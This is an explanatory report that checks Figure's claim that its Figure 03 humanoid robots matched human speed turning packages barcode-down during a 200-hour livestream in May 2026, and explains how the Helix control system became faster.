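# How fast Figure's humanoid robots handle packages compared with human workers

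## What Figure claimed and what job the robots did

Figure is an American robotics company that develops humanoid robots for factories, warehouses and homes. Brett Adcock founded it in 2022 and is its chief executive. Its third model, Figure 03 (F.03), is about 1.7 metres tall and weighs about 60 kilograms. Helix-02, a neural network system that Figure introduced in January 2026, controls the robot's whole body. It runs on computers inside the robot and turns camera images, touch readings and joint positions into movement.

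In May 2026 Figure put a few of these robots at a conveyor belt and livestreamed them turning packages barcode-down. The company had planned a single eight-hour shift, but the run lasted 200 hours. Adcock said the robots worked at about human speed, which he put at about three seconds per package. Nearly every number for the run comes from Figure. The company is claiming human parity, meaning that a robot does a given job as fast as a person. Whether that is true depends on the job, the person used for comparison and how the time is measured.

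### The claim and its wording

Figure held the livestream in response to a challenge from Scott Walter, a robotics industry veteran. Walter had argued publicly that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could match human speed and work an eight-hour shift without intervention (Glitchwire, 2026). Adcock replied that Figure's robots already did this every day. When Walter pressed him to prove it, Adcock wrote, "Texting the film crew, livestream tomorrow" (RoboHorizon, *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It*, 2026).

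Adcock announced the run on X on 13 May, promising a full shift "at human performance levels" and describing the robots as fully autonomous, according to The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* (2026). Taken literally, that promise covers accuracy as well as speed, but his later claims were narrower. TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reported that he claimed parity with human speed on this task, at three seconds per package. Two days into the run, in a Bloomberg Television interview carried by The Star's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), he claimed roughly human speed and mentioned accuracy in turning the barcodes only as a goal, so the claim worth testing is about speed.

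TechRadar described Figure's claim about pace as parity with human workers, while Fox News reported the company's position as the weaker "speeds close to human workers". The difference matters on a job this repetitive. A robot that took 3.3 seconds per package where a person took 3.0 would be close by most standards, but it would handle about 110 fewer packages an hour.

Along with the speed claim, the announcement said the robots would work a full shift without anyone controlling them. Some viewers suspected teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person, but Adcock flatly denied it. Endurance doesn't prove speed, since a robot could run for 200 hours and be slow throughout. But a long run does make the average speed more reliable, because a short lucky stretch has little effect on an average over many hours.

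### From eight hours to 200

In *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, a thread on a robotics mailing list, Alan Timm (2026) attached a screenshot whose file name includes the time 10:17 on the morning of 13 May. At about 9:30 California time on 15 May, he wrote that the run was approaching 48 hours. These messages suggest that the run started at around 9:30 to 10:15 in the morning on 13 May, so it would have reached 200 hours in the early evening of 21 May. That end time is an inference from Timm's messages, not a time Figure published, but the day is unlikely to be wrong. Accounts that start the run on 14 May are a day late, since Adcock opened his post of that date with "Day 2 is Live".

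After the first eight hours, Adcock wrote that there had been no failures and that Figure would continue. The next target was 24 hours according to TechRadar, or 20 according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. The robots passed 24 hours on 14 May. *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* (Jungco, 2026) reported that they had passed 40 hours on 15 May, and Adcock put the total at about 50 in his interview that day. By then Figure planned to run the robots until something failed, according to Traders Union's *Brett Adcock*. Adcock said that nothing failed, and the run ended at 200 hours with a published total of 249,560 packages.

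Notebookcheck's *Simply fascinating*, which covered the run as late as 21 May, attributed the extension to the size of the audience, whereas Adcock had attributed it to the absence of failures. Both may be true, and in either case Figure decided the length of the run as it went along.

By "failure" Adcock evidently meant an event that stops the robots doing the job. His count of failures stayed at zero, although heise online reported that the robots sometimes dropped a package on the floor or set one down wrongly. He also didn't count resets, in which a robot that has got stuck returns to a starting posture or state and handles no packages in the meantime. He told viewers that they would see resets now and then. Human Progress, quoting the magazine Interesting Engineering, made the narrower claim that the whole run had no "hardware failure".

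### The job, step by step

The robot stands at the belt, turns to its left to fetch a package and looks for the barcode. If the barcode is hidden, the robot picks up the package and rotates it in its fingers until the label appears, a movement that Notebookcheck singled out as especially impressive. The robot then places the package barcode-down on the moving belt and turns back for another.

The robots place each package with its barcode facing down so that a scanner can read it. *Scaling Helix*, Figure's article on an earlier version of the same work, describes the same goal. Viewers of the livestream also inferred that there was a scanner. Timm thought it was at the end of the conveyor, and Karim Virani, writing in Messerschmidt's thread *Fwd* (2026), supposed it was underneath the belt. Several news reports said the robots were "scanning" barcodes, but more exactly, the robot locates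 the barcode with its cameras so that a fixed machine further along can read it.

The packages were small, a mixture of boxes and soft shipping bags. Figure's earlier article lists more types for its 2025 trials: rigid boxes, plastic bags, padded envelopes and flat mailers. Soft packages fold and crumple, which makes them harder to grip and their labels harder to find. Coverage of the livestream doesn't give the proportions or weights of the packages, and this matters because the mix affects the pace. If packages arrive in random positions, about half of the flat bags would already have the barcode underneath and need no turning, because a flat bag has only two sides to lie on. Only one in six cube-shaped boxes would arrive the right way up for the scanner, and the rest would need a quarter turn or a half turn. A larger share of bags therefore makes the work easier for both robots and people.

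The reports describe the location differently, but they mostly don't conflict. Notebookcheck and Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, a summary of a Business Insider article, both place the stream at Figure's headquarters in San Jose. The Bloomberg story calls Figure a Sunnyvale company, but this describes the firm rather than the site of the sorting. The words "factory" and "warehouse" also appear, the first in a picture caption in Ticong (2026), *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*. Both words fit the kind of work, but the station was on Figure's own premises, not in a customer's building.

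### Whether the same packages went round

Timm guessed on the first day that the conveyor carried the packages back into the hopper that fed the robot. The investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship told Business Insider as fact that the conveyor was one large loop that kept bringing the same packages back, but his basis for this is unclear. Ticong also wrote of a "package loop". None of these statements came from Figure.

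Figure very likely sent the same packages around in a loop. About a quarter of a million packages in 200 hours is some 30,000 a day. Without a loop, Figure would have had to bring that many new packages into its headquarters every day for more than a week and take the same number away.

A loop doesn't make the package count false, but it means the total is the number of handlings, and one box may account for hundreds of them. The robot still has to find the barcode and turn the package each time if the packages tumble on their way round, for example in a hopper that mixes them. If they stayed flat on the belt, they would come back barcode-down and the robot would have nothing to do. After the first few rounds, though, a closed set of packages brings nothing unexpected. No torn bag or unreadable label arrives from outside, and the supply neither runs out nor surges. If Figure had also trained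 Helix-02 on those same packages, the robots would have had a further advantage that viewers could not see.

Coors-Blankenship concluded that the stream was a test of reliability, not a realistic measure of throughput in a busy fulfilment centre. That seems right about such centres. The loop matters less when comparing the robots with a person at the same belt, because the person would get the same easy supply of packages.

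### Induction and sorting

Figure and nearly everyone who wrote about the livestream called the job package sorting. In the parcel trade, sorting means sending each package to the right place. Rockwell Automation's software page *Warehouse Sorting with Optix* describes it as reading the destination from a barcode label and routing the package to the matching chute. The robots in the livestream did neither, and put every package onto the same belt.

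The robots' job was closer to induction, the work of feeding parcels one at a time, correctly placed, onto a sorting machine. Induction is a recognised job of its own. The robot maker Dexterity sells machines for it and describes one such project in *Autonomous Package Induction for a Global Parcel Carrier*. An induction worker has to separate each parcel from its neighbours and present the label to the scanner, quickly enough to avoid large gaps on the belt, but doesn't need to know where the parcel is going. Figure described its own trials in similar terms in *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, as moving packages from one conveyor to another with the label turned for scanning.

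Even as induction the livestreamed job was a clean version. In *Parcel Sorting Computer Vision* the software company Roboflow lists what its cameras watch for in a working sorting system, and the list is a fair inventory of the troubles that reach such a line:

- parcels that are unsuitable for the conveyor
- parcels that lie side by side or on top of one another
- barcodes that the scanner cannot read, so that the system has to fall back on the written address
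- damaged parcels and hazardous goods
- parcels that end up in the wrong chute

Nobody reported the robots setting aside a damaged parcel or dealing with an unreadable label. Fox News also raised the problems of jammed belts and people walking through the work area. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, told Business Insider that the length of the run was impressive. But she noted that the robot was doing one small part of package sorting, without the range of perception, handling and exceptions that an actual logistics centre demands.

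Three seconds per package is the pace of only one repeated movement, and a parcel worker also has other tasks. A person who stops to tape up a split box handles fewer packages in the same time, even though the taping is part of the job.

### How the robots took turns

Only one robot worked at a time, while two more stood behind it on chargers, ready to take over. Adcock said in the Bloomberg interview that the working robot automatically signals for a replacement when its battery runs low and walks off to charge, and another takes its place. RoboHorizon's *Figure's Humanoid Robots Now Work 24/7, Never Calling in Sick* (2026), which appeared three months before the livestream, reports that a charged robot steps off its dock to free the space for the one coming in. It describes the charger as a two-kilowatt wireless pad that works through the robot's feet and takes about an hour for a full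 charge.

Reports of battery life differ slightly. Adcock spoke of four-hour cycles, heise online reported about four hours, and Particle News reported three to four. Notebookcheck, citing Figure, reported about five hours under peak load. If a charge lasts four hours and takes one hour, two robots could keep the station running continuously, with the third as a spare.

On the first day, however, Timm reported that each robot worked for one hour before the next replaced it. He suggested that either the battery lasted no longer at this level of activity or the robot needed to cool down. The charging figures make the first explanation unlikely. A two-kilowatt pad that fills a battery in an hour delivers at most two kilowatt-hours. To use that much in an hour, a robot would have to draw two kilowatts continuously, about four times what a four-hour battery life implies. Heat or caution seems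 more likely, though Figure may also have changed the schedule later in the run. The schedule affects the pace because every handover takes some working time. Over 200 hours, there would be about 50 handovers with four-hour shifts and about 200 with one-hour shifts.

Most reports counted three robots, which is the number at the station at any one time. Viewers named the first three Bob, Frank and Gary, and Figure then gave them name tags. Timm wrote that Rose replaced Frank on the afternoon of 14 May and that he could find no reason for the change. Jungco therefore counted four robots. heise online, writing at the end, named the three as Bob, Jim and Rose, and Notebookcheck found Frank back at the belt around 21 May. If each name tag stayed with one robot, at least five took part.

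The rotation also affects what the claim of zero failures means. Adcock explained that a robot with a software or hardware problem can leave for maintenance while another takes its place, so the station can run for 200 hours without a failure even if individual robots fail. The rotation doesn't undermine the speed measurement, because only one robot worked at a time and the station's pace is therefore one robot's pace, minus the time lost to handovers. A person couldn't work at the belt for 200 hours either, and a warehouse that runs day and night staffs the same spot in shifts.

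### Measuring the pace

*Seconds per package* is time divided by the number of packages handled. *Throughput* is the number of packages handled per hour at one station, or 3,600 divided by the seconds per package. At 3 seconds per package, a station handles 1,200 packages an hour, or 9,600 in an eight-hour shift without pauses.

Whether scheduled breaks are counted can change the time per package by more than the gap between the robot and the person. *Elapsed time* runs from start to finish, including every break, pause and handover. *Working time* is elapsed time minus scheduled breaks. If a person handles a package every 3 seconds while at the belt and has one hour of breaks in an eight-hour shift, they handle 8,400 packages in seven hours of work. That is 3.0 seconds per package over working time, or about 3.4 over elapsed time (28,800 seconds divided by 8,400). Both figures are correct,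 but the first isn't comparable with a robot's figure over elapsed time.

The two measures of time are nearly the same for the robots, because a station that swaps its robots has no scheduled breaks. Handovers and resets count as lost package-handling time, not as breaks.

Figure has changed how it measures speed. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* divided the robot's throughput, including time for resets, by the throughput in the demonstrations it had learned from. A value of 1.1 meant the robot was 10 percent faster than the demonstrations. But the demonstrators were teleoperators, people working through the robot by remote control, so a value above 1 did not mean the robot was faster than a person working by hand. *Scaling Helix* instead reported the average seconds per package, along with the share of packages with the barcode turned the right way.

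Adcock did not say how the three seconds were measured or how often the robots placed packages correctly. Accuracy can matter as much as how the time was measured, because a package placed with its barcode on top still takes three seconds but can't be read by the scanner. A robot that handled 1,200 packages an hour and placed one in ten wrongly would give the scanner 1,080 readable packages an hour.

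## How the robot handles a package and how it became faster

Helix-02 has three parts that run at different speeds. System 2 interprets the scene and sets a goal, System 1 turns that goal and the sensor readings into movement, and System 0 keeps the robot balanced while it moves. Figure developed Systems 1 and 2 for the original Helix, which it introduced in February 2025, and added System 0 in January 2026.

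Nearly everything Figure has published about how fast its robots handle packages concerns the original Helix on an older robot, Figure 02. Two reports from 2025 describe a series of improvements that cut the time to 4.05 seconds per package. The livestreamed robots were even faster, but Figure hasn't explained how it achieved that further gain.

### One package through Helix-02

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* uses a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher as its main example, so this explanation of how the three systems share the conveyor job is partly an inference.

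System 2 is a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from images and text. It outputs a latent vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the robot should do next. Figure's *Helix* describes the original version, which had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and updated the vector seven to nine times a second. Figure gave no update rate for the version in Helix-02. The goal at a conveyor barely changes from one package to the next, so System 2 probably has less to do there than in a kitchen.

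System 1 is a policy, a network that turns the robot's current readings into an action. It receives the latest vector from System 2, images from the head and palm cameras, touch readings from the fingertips and the position of every joint. It uses these to set a target for each joint, from the legs to the individual fingers, 200 times a second. System 1 doesn't wait for System 2. In the original Helix, System 2 kept overwriting the vector in shared memory, and System 1 used whatever was there, even if it was a tenth of a second old. Figure trained System 1 with a matching delay, so it had learned to work with a slightly outdated vector.

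System 0 converts the joint targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. Reaching to one side shifts the robot's weight, and holding a package in the outstretched hand shifts it further, so the legs and torso have to compensate continuously. System 0 is small, with 10 million parameters. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and more than 200,000 parallel environments with varied conditions. The company says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

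When the robot handles a small box whose label faces away from it, for example, the head cameras show where the box is and System 1 moves a hand towards it. The fingertip sensors detect when the fingers touch the box, and System 1 adjusts the grip. It then rotates the box until the label comes into view, and lowers the box onto the belt with the label underneath. System 0 keeps the robot upright throughout, including when it turns back for the next package.

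In three seconds, System 1 produces 600 sets of joint targets and System 0 produces 3,000 sets of motor commands. If System 2 still runs at its original rate, it updates the goal 21 to 27 times. These totals are calculated from the systems' rates, not reported by Figure, but they suggest that the frequency of commands doesn't limit the robot's pace. The robot needs time to move its arms, and it loses more time to pauses and movements that a better policy would avoid. Most of the improvements Figure reported in 2025 reduced these avoidable pauses and movements.

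### What the palm cameras and fingertip sensors add

When the robot holds a package, its hand hides part of it from the head cameras, possibly including the label or an edge that is about to slip. Figure 03 has a camera in each palm that gives System 1 a close view of the package when this happens. The older robot had to turn the package or move its head to see more.

The fingertip sensors detect forces as small as three grams, roughly the weight of a paperclip. Figure says this is precise enough to tell a secure grip from one that is about to fail. That should help most with soft shipping bags, which change shape in the hand. If the robot detects a slip early, it can tighten its fingers instead of having to pick up the package again.

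Figure demonstrated the new sensors on other tasks: unscrewing a bottle cap, picking one pill out of an organiser, pushing 5 millilitres from a syringe and taking metal parts out of a cluttered box. The evidence from Figure's demonstrations is thin. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that Figure gave no error rates for the dishwasher demonstration and didn't say how many attempts the footage took. Figure also hasn't published a comparison of the robot's package-handling speed with and without the palm cameras and fingertip sensors, so nobody outside the company can say how much time they save.

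### Stereo vision and better demonstrations

Stereo vision produced the largest gain in the first logistics report, from February 2025. The earlier System 1 used monocular images, which give only indirect clues to distance. If the robot's hand closes a centimetre too early, it misses the package and the robot has to try again.

The new version used stereo vision, judging depth from the small differences between the images from two cameras. It also analysed the images at several scales to capture both fine details and the overall layout. Figure merged the two views before passing them to the main part of the network, so that part had no more data to process than before. Throughput rose by 60 percent over versions without stereo, equivalent to cutting the time per package from 8 seconds to 5. The new version could also handle flat envelopes, although it had not been trained on any.

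The second gain came from better demonstrations. Figure removed the teleoperators' slow, missed and failed attempts from the training data, but kept examples in which the operator recovered from bad luck, such as a package that moved unexpectedly, so that the robot would learn to recover too. It also worked with the operators to make their technique more uniform. A policy trained on the selected examples had 40 percent higher throughput than one trained on the unfiltered set, despite a third less data. Figure said that eight hours of well-chosen demonstrations were enough for a capable policy.

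The result makes sense because such policies learn by imitation. *AdaTempo* (2026), a paper on speeding up robot manipulation, points out that policies can reproduce the tempo of their demonstrations as well as the motions. If a third of the examples are slow, the robot learns to be slow some of the time. Inconsistent technique causes a different problem. Figure trained the original Helix with a regression loss, which pulls the output towards the average of the examples. If one operator turns a box to the left and another turns the same box to the right, the average is almost no turn.

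Figure measured the 60 percent and 40 percent speed gains in separate comparisons, so they can't simply be multiplied to conclude that the robot became 2.24 times as fast. Stereo vision and better demonstrations may prevent some of the same fumbles.

Another change in the February report let robots with small physical differences share one policy. Each robot's cameras sit at slightly different angles, and its joints respond slightly differently. Figure trained a separate model to estimate the position of each robot's hands from its own camera images, so that the robot could calibrate itself. A policy trained on one robot's data then worked on several others at what Figure called a comparable level of performance, though it gave no numbers. Without this or a similar method, the pace at the livestream could have changed each time one robot took over from another.

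### Sport mode

Figure also made the robot faster without further training. System 1 plans a short run of consecutive actions, called an *action chunk*, and the robot carries them out at a fixed rate of 200 per second. What Figure calls "Sport mode" squeezes the same planned movement into fewer actions, so it takes less time.

Suppose a chunk contains 100 steps, which take 0.5 seconds at 200 steps per second. Sport mode resamples the movement to 80 steps, which take 0.4 seconds at the same rate. Each new step covers 1.25 of the old ones, and where a new step falls between two old ones, the software blends them according to how close it is to each. The hand still follows the same path to the same place. If the movement is 20 centimetres long, the hand's average speed rises from 40 to 50 centimetres a second.

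Figure described this example as a 20 percent speed-up, but 20 percent is the time saved, and the speed rises by 25 percent. The distinction matters more for the report's main result, that Sport mode worked well up to a "50% speed up". Figure didn't say which measure it meant. If 50 percent is the time saved, 100 steps became 50 and the robot moved twice as fast. If it is the increase in speed, 100 steps became about 67 and the robot moved one and a half times as fast. At that setting the robot was faster than its demonstrations, even counting any time lost to resets.

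Beyond a 50 percent speedup, the gains reversed. Figure said the movements became too imprecise and the robot needed frequent resets. This is partly because following the same path at twice the speed takes four times the acceleration. Motors that could follow the original plan closely start to lag or overshoot, and a package that was held securely is more likely to slip.

A second reason comes from *VOLT* (2026), a study of how to make robots faster than their demonstrations. In one test, the robot skipped some of its planned actions, for example every other one. It performed worse as it skipped more, because it missed actions the task depended on, such as lining up its grippers. The camera images also changed more from one to the next than they had in training, so the policy received sequences unlike those it had learned from, which engineers call *out of distribution*. Glitchwire quoted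 Adcock as saying that a robot on the livestream triggers an automatic reset when its policy goes out of distribution.

Figure's method is gentler than skipping actions because it blends neighbouring steps. It also starts from 200 steps a second, so even a shortened movement remains finely divided. Figure thought this was probably why Sport mode worked as well as it did. But blending doesn't reduce the acceleration or the larger changes between images.

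A calculation with made-up numbers shows how a faster movement can lower the throughput. Say a package takes 4 seconds at normal speed and a reset takes 20 seconds:

- At one and a half times the speed, the movement takes 2.67 seconds. If one package in 100 causes a reset, resets add an average of 0.2 seconds, for a total of 2.87.
- At twice the speed, the movement takes 2 seconds. If one package in 15 now causes a reset, resets add 1.33 seconds, for a total of 3.33.

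The robot in the second case looks faster until something goes wrong, but it handles fewer packages in an hour. Other researchers also distinguish the requested speed from the achieved speed. *FreeSpeed* (2026) studies a more general form of the same technique. The user sets the rate, where 1 is the original speed, and the test measures how often the robot succeeds and how much faster it finishes the task.

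A uniform speed-up also applies the same rate to every movement, even though a robot can reach across empty space much faster than it can close its fingers on a crumpled bag. *AdaTempo* describes methods that vary the speed within a task according to how complex the movement is or how closely the robot is following its plan. The February report describes only a uniform speed-up, and Figure hasn't said whether the livestreamed robots used Sport mode.

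### Why earlier robots paused

The older robot lost some of its time standing still. In its second logistics report, from June 2025, Figure wrote that a basic version of the policy often "idles in long pauses" because it couldn't track how much time had passed since its situation last changed. Stereo vision made the grasps cleaner but didn't remove the pauses.

The robot can get stuck because its policy sees only the present. Human operators sometimes hold still, for instance while a package comes within reach. A one-second wait, recorded at 200 steps a second, produces 200 nearly identical moments. The next action is to keep still in 199 of them and to move in only one. A policy that learns from this recording will almost always keep still when it sees that scene, which leaves the scene unchanged and leads to the same response again. The operator knew that a second had passed, but the robot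 has no record of it and can stay still for much longer than any person did in the demonstrations. Figure mentions only the missing sense of time; the rest of this explanation follows from how imitation learning works.

Longer action chunks would be one solution. If the policy plans half a second ahead, its plan includes the start of the next movement for about half of a one-second wait. If it plans a full second ahead, the plan includes it for nearly all of the wait. But the robot would then act on readings up to a second old while the belt kept moving. Figure rejected longer chunks because they would slow the robot's reactions. *AutoSpeed* (2026), another paper on the speed of robot movement, describes the same trade-off, in which long chunks make movement more consistent but leave the robot with older information.

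Figure gave the policy two forms of memory. The first was a short-term visual memory, which combines information from recent video frames. A robot without it could inspect one side of a package, turn the package over and then inspect the first side again. Visual memory let the policy use a glimpse of a label from a moment earlier to turn the package straight back to that angle. According to Figure, this removed the repeated turning and saved about half a second per package.

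The second was a *state history*, a record of the recent positions of the hands, torso and head. This gave the policy information about elapsed time that it had lacked. It could now distinguish hands that had just stopped from hands that had been still for a second, even when the camera images looked the same. The state history also let the robot replan more often without losing track of what it was doing, so it could correct a poor grasp partway through.

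Figure also added force feedback, which let the policy detect when a hand touched a package or pressed it against the belt. The robot could then stop a downward movement on contact. Figure credited the combination of state history and force feedback with ending the stalls, but state history is the more likely reason, since force feedback doesn't measure how long the robot has been waiting.

The June report also describes habits that the robot learned from its demonstrators. It flicked soft bags to turn them over, pushed one package along while reaching for the next, and patted wrinkled plastic flat so that the scanner could read the label. The overlapping arm movements save time. Patting makes the barcode easier to read, but it takes time, so a policy trained only for speed would drop it.

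### More data and a larger network

To test how much the amount of training data mattered, Figure then trained the same network on about 10, 20, 40 and 60 hours of demonstrations. It measured the average seconds per package and the share of packages that ended up with the barcode facing down, which it calls barcode success. It also tried a larger network, with 50 percent more parameters in the part that produces the movements.

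| Version | Seconds per package | Correct-placement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours of demonstrations | 6.84 | 88.2% |
| 60 hours of demonstrations | 4.31 | 94.4% |
| 60 hours, larger network | 4.05 | above 92% |
| Figure's headline | 4.05 | ~95% |

Training the robot on six times as much data raised its throughput from about 526 to 835 packages an hour and cut the share of wrongly placed packages from 11.8 to 5.6 percent. More examples probably help with both speed and accuracy, because a robot that has seen a similar package hesitates less and turns it correctly the first time.

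In June, Figure varied only the amount of data and concluded that performance was still rising steadily with more of it and that the policy had not yet had enough. In the February report, a smaller set of selected demonstrations had beaten a larger, unselected set. The two results are consistent, because good examples help more than poor ones and adding more good examples helps further.

The headline in the last row combines results from two versions, and no version in the published results achieved both numbers. The smaller network placed 94.4 percent of packages correctly, slightly below the headline's 95 percent, and took 4.31 seconds per package. The larger network took 4.05 seconds, but Figure said only that its accuracy stayed above 92 percent. It was therefore only about a quarter of a second faster, and it may have placed up to 8 percent of packages wrongly, compared with under 6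 percent for the smaller network.

Figure said that handling time had fallen from about 5.0 seconds per package to 4.05, and that correct placement had risen from about 70 percent. The 5.0 seconds came from a simplified set of packages, whereas the later tests included soft and flat ones, so comparing the two times understates the improvement. Handling times can be compared fairly across tests only if the packages are alike.

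### From 4.05 seconds to under three

Figure's published total for the livestream works out to slightly under 3 seconds per package over the full 200 hours. That is at least 26 percent less time per package than the earlier 4.05 seconds, or at least 35 percent higher throughput. Figure has not published an explanation for the improvement. Several causes are plausible, and all of them could have contributed.

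Figure introduced a new version of the robot, Figure 03, in October 2025. The company said that the robot's actuators, the motors that drive the joints, could move twice as fast as before, and that the main benefit was faster picking and placing. The new cameras deliver twice as many frames per second with a quarter of the delay, so the robot acts on more recent images. A policy that imitates its demonstrators keeps to their pace, so faster motors don't automatically make the robot faster. They do let teleoperators demonstrate the job faster, and they let Sport mode speed up the robot further before the movements become imprecise.

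Sport mode might account for the whole difference. Resampling 100 steps to 74 would reduce 4.05 seconds to 3.0 if all of that time was movement and nothing else went wrong. This speedup is well within the 50 percent that Figure reported as workable, on either reading of the percentage. However, the June report doesn't mention Sport mode, so the 4.05 seconds may already include it.

Training on more data is another possible way to reduce the time per package. Between 10 and 60 hours of demonstrations, each doubling of the data cut that time by about 16 percent on average. If that trend continued with the same network, Figure would reach 3 seconds per package with roughly 245 hours. This estimate extrapolates from only the 10-hour and 60-hour results of one test, and the trend would end once the robot was as fast as its demonstrators. But 245 hours is a realistic amount for Figure, which had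 already used about 500 hours of demonstrations to train the original Helix.

The packages in the livestream may also have been easier to handle than those in the 2025 tests, which would lower the average time even if the robot hadn't improved. Figure hasn't said how the two sets compared.

Figure's next major publication on Helix covered household chores instead of packages. In September 2026, Adcock (2026) announced Helix 2.5 with a test in 30 rented homes that were new to the robots. *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock by Modern Robotics & A.I., reports that the robots completed 237 of 420 trials and that Figure had published few numbers from its deployments.

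A Korean summary on the PyTorch Korea forum, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), explains that the older system, Helix-02, relied on data from the places where the robots would work. If that was also true of the conveyor in San Jose, the robots had practised on that belt, and perhaps on those packages, before the livestream began.

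## Working out the robots' pace, including the pauses

Over the full 200 hours, the robots handled one package every 2.885 seconds on average, based on 720,000 seconds and Figure's published total of 249,560 packages. Asia Business Daily's *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours* gives the same rate as 1,248 packages an hour. Adcock had claimed three seconds per package, which would have meant 240,000 packages over the same period, so the robots handled about 4 percent more than his figure implied.

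The average of 2.885 seconds per package is over elapsed time, so it includes every pause, reset and handover between robots. The robots must have worked faster than that between interruptions. Figure hasn't published this faster pace or said how much time the interruptions took.

### The counts during the run

A timer and a package counter ran on screen throughout the livestream, according to El Output's *Humanoid robots working live 24 hours a day on warehouse tasks*. News outlets quoted the counter at various points, and The Machine Herald collected several of the readings. Dividing each count by the elapsed time gives the average pace since the start of the run.

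The table shows this average for nine of the reported counts. The fourth column shows when a station working at a steady 2.885 seconds per package would have reached the same count. Both columns are this report's calculations, not Figure's.

| Reported time | Reported count | Elapsed seconds per package | Time at a steady 2.885 seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | more than 10,000 | 2.88 | 8 h 1 min | El Output |
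| more than 17 hours | more than 22,000 | 2.78 | 17 h 38 min | Ticong |
| 24 hours | more than 28,000 | 3.09 | 22 h 26 min | Jungco |
| about 26 hours | 33,137 | 2.82 | 26 h 33 min | The Machine Herald |
| 30 hours | more than 38,000 | 2.84 | 30 h 27 min | Jungco |
| about 50 hours | close to 60,000 | 3.00 | 48 h 5 min | The Star |
| 72 hours | 88,000 | 2.95 | 70 h 31 min | The Machine Herald |
| 81 hours | 101,391 | 2.88 | 81 h 15 min | The Machine Herald |
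| 200 hours | 249,560 | 2.885 | 200 h | Asia Business Daily |

Rounding could explain nearly all of the apparent variation in pace, which ranges from 2.78 to 3.09 seconds per package. Five of the eight earlier counts fit a steady pace to within 40 minutes. The other three are the round numbers 28,000, 60,000 and 88,000. At a steady pace, the station would have passed each of them one and a half to two hours before the reported time. People who quote a running total often give the last milestone instead of the current count.

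Whether the robots matched Adcock's three-second claim depends on the exact package count, which he gave as "more than 28,000". Exactly 28,000 packages in 24 hours works out to 3.09 seconds each, slower than he claimed. But Humanoid Guide reported that he also said the robots had handled more than 30,000 by that morning, and Goargula AI News (2026) gives that number for the 24-hour mark. At 30,000 packages, the average is 2.88 seconds. Both statements can be true, since 30,000 is also more than 28,000.

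The higher number fits better with the counts before and after it. If the counter had stood at 28,000 after 24 hours, the robots would have taken 4.2 seconds per package over the previous seven hours and 1.4 seconds over the next two. Nothing else in the reports suggests that they slowed down so much overnight or that they could work at 1.4 seconds per package.

Adcock said in the Bloomberg interview that the robots had handled close to 60,000 packages in about 50 hours, which works out to 3.0 seconds each. He probably rounded the hours up, because Timm wrote that morning that the run was approaching 48 hours. At 60,000 packages in 48 hours, the pace is 2.88 seconds each.

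The final total is by far the best measure of the robots' pace, because a timing error matters less over a longer run. The counter showed 33,137 packages at "about 26 hours", and a half-hour error either way would put the average anywhere from 2.77 to 2.88 seconds per package. After 200 hours, the same error changes the average by less than a hundredth of a second. The end time is also unlikely to be far off, because Figure's staff counted down to the 200-hour mark together, according to Asia Business Daily.

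### Whether the robots slowed down

Between hour 81 and hour 200, the robots handled 148,169 packages in 119 hours, or one every 2.891 seconds. In the first 81 hours, they had averaged 2.876 seconds per package. If these figures are exact, the robots slowed by half a percent, or about seven packages an hour.

Even that small difference may come from rounding. If the counter reached 101,391 at 81 hours and 15 minutes, and a reporter rounded the time to 81 hours, the pace was the same before and after. If it reached that number any later, the robots sped up slightly. Even if the reported time is off by half an hour in either direction, the pace changed by less than 2 percent.

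A slowdown would not have been surprising, because fingertips wear, joints heat up, and packages that go round a loop for eight days become battered and harder to grip. The counts rule out a large, lasting slowdown from any of these causes, but the robots could still have had a slow hour. If they had worked at half speed for one hour after hour 81, they would have handled about 620 fewer packages, and the average time per package over the remaining 119 hours would have risen by only about 0.01 seconds.

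The steady pace also describes the station as a whole, where Figure could replace any robot that was wearing out. To show that a single Figure 03 keeps its speed for 200 hours of work, Figure would have to publish package counts for each robot.

### What the counter counted

Figure hasn't explained what made the counter go up by one. El Output describes the number as packages "checked or handled", which could mean two different things. Polymarket, a betting site, used the word "pushed" in the title of its market on the count, *# of Packages Pushed by Figure's F.03 Robots by May 21* (2026). The market's rules settled bets by the number shown on the livestream and didn't define a package. Traders had put about $148,000 through the market when Polymarket's page gave its odds, so some viewers had a reason to watch the counter closely, but their bets would settle on the displayed number even if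 it was wrong.

The counter could have worked in several ways, and each would make a different kind of error:

- If it counted successful barcode scans, it would miss packages with the label facing the wrong way, and the robots handled more packages than Figure reported.
- If a camera or light beam counted everything passing along the belt, the total would include packages that the robot pushed along without turning.
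- If the robot's software counted placing movements, the total might include some movements that left nothing on the belt.

On the first day, Timm thought the counter was, "if anything", undercounting. That best fits a barcode scanner, which could miss the boxes he saw land with their labels facing sideways. However, he was watching in the background while he worked, and he didn't publish a count of his own.

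Only a fairly large counting error would change the conclusion about speed. If the counter missed 2 percent of the packages, the true average was 2.83 seconds per package. If 2 percent of its counts were false, the average was 2.94 seconds. The average would exceed three seconds only if the counter had overcounted by more than 9,560 packages, or nearly 4 percent.

Thousand Miles AI pointed out in *Figure AI's 81-hour livestream* that anyone watching could verify the pace by sampling part of the footage. Counting packages by hand for an hour and comparing the total with the on-screen counter would have revealed an error of a few percent, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

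The calculated pace depends on the timer as well as the counter. If the timer had stopped whenever the robots did, the 200 hours would leave out the pauses, and the true pace would be slower than the calculated one. Thousand Miles AI also raised this possibility and asked Figure to publish any footage it had excluded from the running time.

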